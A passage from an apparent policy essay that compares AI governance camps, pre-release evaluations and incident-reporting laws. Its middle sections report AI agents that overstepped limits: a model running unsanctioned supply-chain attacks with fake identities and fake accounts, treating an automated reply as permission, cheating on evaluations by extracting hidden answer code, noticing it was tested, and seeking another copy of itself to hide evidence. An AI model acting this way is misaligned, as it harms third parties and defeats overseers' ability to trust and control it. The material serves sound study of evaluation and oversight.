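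Making the pause depend on staffing answers a common complaint about licensing, that governments would start deciding before they were competent to judge. But if Congress refused to fund the department, the pause would continue indefinitely. Halt advocates might accept that as the safer way for the plan to fail, though most other people would not. The bill has little chance in the present Congress.

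### Building the brakes first

Many people who work on advanced AI want the means to slow it down without committing to using them. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies also endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog.

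In a letter, AI workers asked the American government to back international work on the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter resembles Buterin's proposal for a soft pause in this respect. The Sanders bill would instead stop work first and build the institutions afterwards.

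The argument for asking a government is that companies cannot easily slow down alone, because one that does loses ground to those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Measurement helps if it lets each company see that the others have slowed down, because each can then agree to slow down only as long as the others do, but it doesn't help with a company that would rather win than cooperate.

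The request is harder to meet than it sounds because it covers "automated AI development," which means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. This work happens inside the companies, so adoption statistics and tests of released models would not detect it. Testers would have to find out how much of a company's research its models do, and whether this is speeding up progress. A company might let a government check this, though it could hardly let a competitor do so.

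### Ranking rivals and guarding the lead

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, makes the race camp's case for evaluation. It argues that American models are ahead, so the dangers testers find in them probably preview what hostile countries will soon have. A government that wants to win therefore has reason to test whether its own country's best models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. The plan assigned this work to the American testing centre, in partnership with developers, and urged federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

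The plan also called for testing foreign systems for back doors and signs of political influence, and for assessing how widely people used those systems and the state of international competition. It called for statistical agencies to study AI's effects on jobs, using data such as the Census Bureau's business survey, and for the government to prepare for AI incidents. The plan therefore includes all three instruments of measurement capacity to some extent, even though its purpose is to win the race.

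The centre's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models shows how such tests help the race camp. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted to derail them. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance.

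A company choosing a model for its customer service should want to know these things, whatever it thinks of the race. But most of the results are comparisons. One model can be 12 times as easy to hijack as another while both are too weak to do much harm, or two models can tie while both are dangerous. A ranking is often enough for the race camp because it shows who is ahead and which foreign products to avoid. A halt advocate needs to know how far each model is from a dangerous level of capability, and a hospital needs a list of the flaws a model can exploit.

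For this reason, the Kimi K3 scores mentioned earlier can support opposite conclusions. A race supporter sees an American lead worth protecting, while a halt supporter is likely to worry more about how good the leading American models already are at hacking.

The other purpose of the tests is to protect the lead. If tests show that an American model is very good at hacking, a foreign intelligence service has more reason to steal its weights, and the government has more reason to help the company guard them. Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on a stronger model's answers, to copy some abilities without stealing anything. Willison quotes Anthropic's call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", alongside which the company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

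Race advocates usually oppose domestic licensing, and Executive Order 14409 ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. But these advocates are willing to restrict what foreigners can obtain and which foreign products officials can use. So an evaluation may well lead to a restriction under a race plan, though normally on someone other than the American developer.

### The same six questions

Advocates of the normal-technology view, diffusion, defence, a halt and a race all want the government to measure something. The table compares the camps on the same six questions used earlier for drugs, cars and the two testing bodies. The halt column combines the treaty and the Sanders bill.

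| | Normal technology | Diffusion | d/acc and open source | Halt | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the authority measure? | Misuse, safety measures, incidents, use | Adoption, skills, output, jobs | Offensive abilities, marginal risk | Training operations, methods, capabilities | Rivals' abilities and flaws; security risks in American models |
| At what stage? | Before and after release | After release | Before release where possible, and after | Before and during training; before deployment | Before and after release |
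| How does it get access? | Voluntary tests; compulsory disclosure | Surveys and company records | Published weights; early access by consent | Compulsory reports and inspections | Agreements at home; published weights and intelligence abroad |
| Who sees the result? | The public, with sensitive details for defenders | The public | Defenders first, then the public | Both governments under the treaty; the department under the bill | Officials and the developer; the public in part |
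| Who may act on it? | Lawmakers, several agencies, defenders | Educators, employers, labour agencies | Defenders, developers, courts | Inspectors, the technical body, the department | Security agencies, government buyers, developers |
| What follows from a bad result? | Better defences or a change of policy | Training or help for firms | Patches and lawsuits; in an emergency, Buterin's soft pause | No training or no release | Tighter security, or limits on exports and foreign products |

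The five camps do not endorse the same measure, but four of them could use the same laboratory. The exception is the diffusion camp, which needs labour economists with payroll records. Their work has little in common with testing whether a model can break into a power station, and funding one does not help the other. Ding and a halt advocate are therefore asking for different offices when they both ask the government to monitor AI.

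The other four need people who can design a realistic hacking test or judge whether a model's advice would really help someone in a biology laboratory. They also need test methods that give similar results when another team repeats them, and secure computers on which testers can run an unreleased model without leaking its weights. All of this costs money every year, because a test that was difficult for last year's models may be too easy for the next ones. Funding this work doesn't commit anyone to a licence, a pause or a race. Halt plans need more, especially chip specialists and inspectors, whom a normal-technology advocate might not want to pay for.

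Both camps support testing, but they disagree about secrecy. Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of a training site, but they would still remember what they had seen. A race advocate would object that this gives away the information the tests were meant to protect. Open-source advocates object that race plans keep too much secret, because classified results can't help the volunteers who maintain the at-risk software.

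The plans divide differently over whether cooperation should be compulsory. Scher and colleagues expect some chip owners to refuse and the two governments to suspect each other of hiding chips anyway, so their treaty could not rely on volunteers. Narayanan and Kapoor would compel companies to disclose certain facts. Race advocates prefer voluntary agreements because they fear delay, but a legal duty to hand over a model quickly and in secret might be acceptable to them. A bargain may be easier to reach on access than on any other point, provided that the law does not also let officials hold back the model's release.

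The consequence of a bad result also affects what testers can learn. A company that knows a test may end its product has good reason to show the testers as little as possible, while one that will only get a list of flaws to fix may gladly help them. Giving a voluntary testing body the power to block releases could therefore mean it learns less. The FDA avoids this problem because the law requires companies to produce the evidence. A testing body that could block releases would need a similar power to demand information.

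### Six writers on auditing

The best evidence that people with opposed forecasts can agree on evaluation is the joint article by Narayanan, Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Besides auditing and government expertise, the six agree with halt advocates on several points. They accept that nobody has solved the problem of training AI systems to behave as people want, and that current trends will produce misaligned systems whose faults evaluations often miss. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it control of critical systems. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and detailed reports from developers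 on why they believe their systems are safe.

Their most specific concern is that a company could rapidly improve its AI in secret by using AI to do the research. The *AI 2027* team thinks this could cause an explosion in capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow it down. All six nonetheless think that governments should watch for it and that companies should quickly publish their incidents, relevant evaluation results and latest capability trends. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories would need similar information, but they work for the companies that hold it.

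The article in Asterisk does not specify what a government should do with a bad result, and it mentions neither licences nor pauses. It proposes a legal duty for developers to be transparent about their safety measures, but leaves open whether officials could demand an unreleased model, how long an audit may take, and who decides when an auditor and a developer disagree. These omissions were probably necessary, because Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find.

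The two sides disagree even about what some test scores mean. All six people think that AI may match or beat human experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such scores reveal little about whether AI can do the corresponding jobs. The *AI 2027* team thinks the gap between scores and job performance is smaller, and it regards certain tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. If a model got a perfect score on one of those tests, the *AI 2027* team might want urgent action while Narayanan and Kapoor might want a better test. The group plans to develop measurements that would show which forecast is coming true, and these might be more useful to a government than another statement of shared principles.

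### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1995, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of accord an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because it keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law without settling which reason is right.

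Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 paper. They argued that researchers concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with its long-term dangers could work together on selected policies while keeping their different views. Hiring government testers is a good example of such a policy, because a halt advocate, a race advocate and Narayanan can all support it for different reasons.

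Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. For example, nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. "The government should evaluate dangerous AI" is an agreement of this kind. It names an activity but leaves open which models are dangerous and what the government should do about them, so advocates who have agreed only on salaries may mistakenly believe they have agreed on a policy.

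These plans differ in how they would respond to a dangerous test result. Suppose testers find, two weeks before release, that an American model can take over the network of a typical power company. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably want the power companies warned and helped, and might welcome a short voluntary delay. Buterin would also want the maintainers of the vulnerable software to get the details. A race advocate might prefer to classify the finding, guard the weights and consider whether American agencies could use the technique abroad. Sanders and Casar would want the department to withhold approval. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would have tried to prevent the training run. If they had found the ability during an approved run, the technical body would have told China.

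Officials cannot follow all of this advice. They cannot both keep the finding from China and report it to Chinese inspectors, and the technique is of little use to American spies once officials have told every software maintainer about it. They would have to choose within two weeks, before the release date, and doing nothing would let the model go on sale.

A good result can also divide the camps. If the testers find nothing, a race advocate will see no reason to delay the release. A halt advocate will still believe that nobody should have trained the model, and can reply that the test may have missed something, citing Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement that evaluations often fail to detect misalignment.

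## Whether tests before release can show how dangerous a model is

Every camp's plan for responding to a bad test result depends on the result being worth acting on. Opponents of licensing doubt that any test can show that a model is safe to release, because harm also depends on who uses the model, what they use it for, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Supporters reply that some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting, and that testers have already found several of them.

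### What a model cannot know about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor made the opponents' argument in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is again phishing. The damage comes from the web page that the email links to, and the attacker has no reason to show that page to the model. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. A more capable model would not help, because it would lack the same information.

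They apply the same reasoning to other threats. Most of the questions someone would ask in order to make a pathogen are ordinary biology questions. They add that a propagandist can use a model's accurate news summary by putting it in a misleading context, and they cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times more to vaccine hesitancy than false ones.

The essay allows a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It originally included intimate images made without consent, but the authors withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They limited their claim mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents and other failures.

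They still saw a use for red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack or misuse a system, because it could show what criminals would soon be able to do. They thought it pointless to ask whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They wanted outsiders to lead the red teaming because a developer has an incentive not to test its own model thoroughly. If it built the best possible hacking tools around the model, it might discover that it was about to release a weapon it could not fix.

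Since then they have accepted some audits before deployment and voluntary tests that give defenders time to prepare. The original claim still stands, because a test that helps defenders know what to expect does not certify that a model is safe.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that developers should sometimes intervene in the model itself and sometimes in the system or setting around it. He thought blanket statements for or against either approach were unhelpful. His objection is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede it by allowing exceptions, so the disagreement is about how many exceptions there are. In 2024 hacking did not seem to be an exception, because Narayanan and Kapoor had found with colleagues that open models added little to the existing risk from automated searches for software flaws.

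### What the hacking tests found

Two years later, hacking is the supporters' strongest example. UK AISI tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an intrusion into a company network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

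Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and each tended to finish about half its attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about a quarter of the time. The results show much more clearly that models had begun to complete a whole attack, which none had done before.

This range was fairly easy, however. AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. The institute therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 it announced that two models had solved it. Luck does not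 explain the difference between those two and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Developers' own tests have found similar abilities before release. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra built an attack that, once a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

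Even this ability isn't harmful in every context, since a browser maker would want a tool that finds such flaws. But the context varies much less than it does with an email, because a great many people and organisations use the same few browsers. Until the maker issues a patch, someone who can break into one of these browsers can attack nearly everyone who uses it. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot about the danger without knowing who the attacker will be.

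### From a simulated network to a real one

It is harder to say how many real organisations such a model could break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats about Zero Energy. The network had automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team to respond, no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations use. The testers had turned off one Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details.

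Other simplifications probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it thought that better software around them or a larger budget might improve the results. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a limit of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half its runs. In July AISI had found that raising such limits changes the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress.

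Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's design. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

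To estimate that share, the NCSC would need to inspect a sample of real networks, because testing Astra again would not reveal it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Even if a government knows exactly how well a model hacks, it can't know how much damage the model's release will do unless it also knows the state of the country's defences.

How dangerous a model is also depends on how the developer releases it. AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. They would be more accurate for an open-weight model of the same ability, because users can remove its safeguards. Haigh expects open models that can hack about as well as Astra to appear during 2027.

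A decision made on release day can also miss evidence that arrives later. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its report on the model's abilities and safeguards, on 3 September 2026, as it began the release. Around then, the security company Irregular tested the model against current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on the "Elite" ones. AISI's results from Zero Energy appeared about three months later. The two tests had different targets, so their findings don't contradict each other. But an official reassured by the unsolved challenges in September would have had less reason to be by December, when the model was already on the market.

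### Attacks that nobody asked for

Some dangers come from the model's own conduct. In the July 2026 tests in which AI agents broke AISI's rules, the agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributed 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. It then looked for the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

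It did this safely by having other language models simulate everything the agent touched, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains. The agent's task was to complete a cybersecurity test. In some runs it went on to attack software outside the test through a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into an open-source project that other programs depend on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

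Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. It still occasionally completed an attack after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

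This is stronger evidence for the supporters than any hacking score, because the model exceeded limits that its operator had set, and testers can look for that without knowing who the customers will be. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on an attacker who hides the purpose of a request, and nobody did that here.

Even so, the setting affects the result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own simulation of a wider range of tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. Astra did search for passwords and other credentials more often. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's total would call Astra the safer model, the opposite of what they would conclude from the British test alone. Both conclusions could be right about different situations, which suggests that a regulator should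 ask for several tests and distrust any single ranking.

### When a model notices the test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have acted differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. Researchers use the broader term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits six days after publishing the card, which now states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

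A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a game may attack targets it would leave alone in reality, and one that expects an inspection may behave unusually well. Evaluators can't correct for the bias with a simple safety margin if they don't know its direction. AISI read the transcripts, considered earlier incidents and judged it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

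Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found its open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it meant that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

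A licence that depended on good behaviour in tests would therefore reward developers whose models had learned to hide bad behaviour as well as those whose models had improved. METR thinks that evaluators cannot tell the two apart by testing a model just before release, and that they need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Good answers and failed experiments

In biology and chemistry, the uncertainty is whether a model's knowledge makes people more capable. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release of December 2025, claimed that the best systems did better than researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. It also claimed that they helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them.

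A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 had less alarming results. Some of its 153 novices had access to mid-2025 AI models, and 5.2% of them completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helped. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the results are compatible with AI having nearly doubled the success rate. They do make it unlikely that those models turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have followed. Laboratory trials take months, so they may not finish within a pre-release review, which may last only weeks.

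Question tests are much faster, and DualChem, the chemistry benchmark described earlier, is one of the more careful examples. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale AI, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get from a model. But the benchmark scores the answers, and nobody has to carry them out. The best models were right about 67% of the time. Suppose a procedure needs ten correct answers and the model's errors are independent. A novice who can't spot a mistake would then get through with a probability of

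0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. A trained chemist who caught most of the errors would do far better with the same model. The score alone doesn't show which of them it helps.

DualChem reveals more about the models' judgement. Sehwag's team expected them to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more freely in the opposite case, but found no such pattern. Supporters of testing can point out that researchers found this fault in the models without waiting for anyone to be hurt. However, Sehwag's example question, how to synthesise a protein, is the sort that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. The process is the same whether the product is useful or harmful, so a model that refused to describe it would withhold it from honest chemists too.

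### Three scores for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose release the American government restricted in 2026, shows what could happen if a licence depended on a score. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the horizon three ways. The last two columns apply two invented legal limits, above which a model could not be sold.

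| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Limit of 40 hours | Limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Allowed | Allowed |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Blocked | Allowed |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Blocked | Blocked |

The model is the same in every row, but under either limit its release would depend on the scoring rule, and each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes several of the most informative long tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but in a licensing test this would lower the measured horizon of a model that cheated and make approval easier. Breaking into a test's hidden files is also a skill that should worry a safety regulator.

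A published range is still informative. METR said that none of the three numbers was robust and that the high rate of cheating was itself a finding. It then used other test scores shared by OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. A government could plan around these judgments without choosing among the three scores.

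METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before it could publish the post. It said it had not changed any of its conclusions as a result. But METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Better tests, or no gate

Some of these problems require better tests. Kapoor told the Associated Press that testers should examine every step an agent takes. In METR's case, a tester who checked only the final answers would have recorded Sol's cheating as success and reported the largest figure without knowing that anything was wrong. Sol's cheating was not unusual, since AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations. Nobody can read all the material from a run that uses 73 million tokens, so AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators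 find the parts worth checking.

Testers can also allow larger budgets, add active defenders and agree on a scoring rule before they see the results. METR's yes-or-no judgement about automated research shows that a licensing office need not rely on a single number either. It could weigh several kinds of evidence, as FDA reviewers do. The three scores are therefore a good argument against a numerical threshold but a weaker one against gates in general. Relying on judgement would give officials more discretion, which Narayanan and Kapoor fear they would abuse.

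Tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one, and improving them would not remove this imbalance. If a model breaks into a network, testers know that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with more time, better tools or a reason to try. AISI described its Zero Energy results as showing the models' minimum abilities, which is what successful attacks can establish.

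That counts heavily against a licence that requires a developer to prove its model safe. It counts less against a power to stop a release after testers have found something specific, because using that power, like giving an early warning, only requires tests that can detect a danger. Officials would still have to judge whether the danger outside the laboratory was large enough to justify stopping the release, and to do so they would need to know how well findings before release predict harm afterwards.

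A study could check whether tests before release show how dangerous a model is. Before each release, testers would record the abilities they had found and the kinds of attack they expected to become more common. Investigators would then spend a year or more tracing real incidents to the models involved, and compare the harm linked to models that had alarming results with the harm linked to other models. If the two groups differed little, the study would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor. If the models with alarming results were linked to far more harm of the predicted kinds, the case for acting on tests before release would be much stronger than it is now.

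Any comparison of test results with later attacks would have to account for what was done in response to each test. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so a lack of attacks using it could mean that the warning was mistaken or that the restriction worked. Investigators would also need to know which model an attacker had used, which is harder to establish for open-weight models.

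The study could settle the dispute for intrusions and fraud, which happen often enough to compare rates, but not for rare disasters. If 20 important models appeared each year and each had a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, ten years would produce about two catastrophes, far too few to compare one group of models with another. For pandemics, governments would have to rely on laboratory trials with newer models and many more participants.

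## Whether incident reports arrive in time

People who doubt that tests can predict harm can still learn from harm that has already happened, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor support adverse-event reporting. The reports also come from real networks with real users, unlike AISI's tests, which used simulated networks. But learning from incidents protects people only if the first harms are small, somebody notices them, and the news reaches others before something worse happens. Supporters of pre-approval doubt that all three conditions will hold. In 2026, AI agents at several companies got into other organisations' systems during training and testing, and the dates of those incidents allow a partial check of these conditions.

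### What nine other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine American industries handle incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It identifies seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The last column of this table shows what California and New York have chosen in their laws on advanced AI.

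| Design choice | Options | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Mainly learning, with fines for failing to report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | Developers must and the public may, to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, plus some thefts of model weights |
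| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory for developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Officials may share reports, and send lawmakers an anonymised yearly summary |

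The goal of an incident reporting system affects most other choices about its design. To learn from incidents, officials need people to volunteer their own mistakes, and few will do so if it could lead to a fine. But holding companies to account requires names and penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and they suggest that a government that wants both may need more than one system.

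The same conflict affects who should receive the reports. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems because they can act on what they learn, but a regulator may prefer not to hear about failures that reflect badly on it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed its main voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a body without regulatory powers.

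By this reasoning, UK AISI and CAISSI are suitable places to send voluntary reports, since neither can punish anyone. The comparison with NASA is imperfect, however, because a developer that tells CAISSI about an escape may reasonably fear that other officials will restrict its model, whereas a pilot who admits a mistake to NASA is unlikely to make another agency ground the fleet.

Wei and Heim count both harms and near misses as incidents. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it harms anyone. They are also easy to conceal, since there is no victim to complain.

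Aviation avoids this problem partly by having many witnesses. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation authority. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports, and they add details to another 7% that others had already sent in.

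When an AI agent leaves its test environment, only the company that ran the test has a full record, and the only other person likely to notice is whoever the agent attacks. Independent databases do not fill this gap. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and Wei and Heim found that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

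### Fifteen days in California, 72 hours in New York

California's SB 53 has been in force throughout the events described below. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the problem the law addresses as an evidence dilemma, in which officials may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

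The section of the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly summary of incidents.

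New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or, if earlier, when they learn enough to reasonably believe so. The earlier starting point removes an incentive to investigate slowly. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents both the deadline and the starting point as improvements on California's law. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

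Much more depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The text published by the New York State Senate, whose definition closely follows California's, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
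- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An escape that injures nobody is therefore reportable only if the model deceived the developer and the escape indicated a risk of disaster on that scale, conditions that few near misses would meet.

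The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not the model's abilities, so filing it is closer to registering a business than to seeking approval for a release.

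The European Union's AI Act has two relevant reporting duties. Article 73, which Wei and Heim mention, covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment without requiring 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, so it covers much smaller events than the American laws do. It is less clear whether it applies to a prototype that a company never intends to sell.

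### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that they advance a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan and follow a workshop that NIST held in May. Unlike the state laws, the practices cover failures of control even if nobody is hurt.

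The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep people in charge. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

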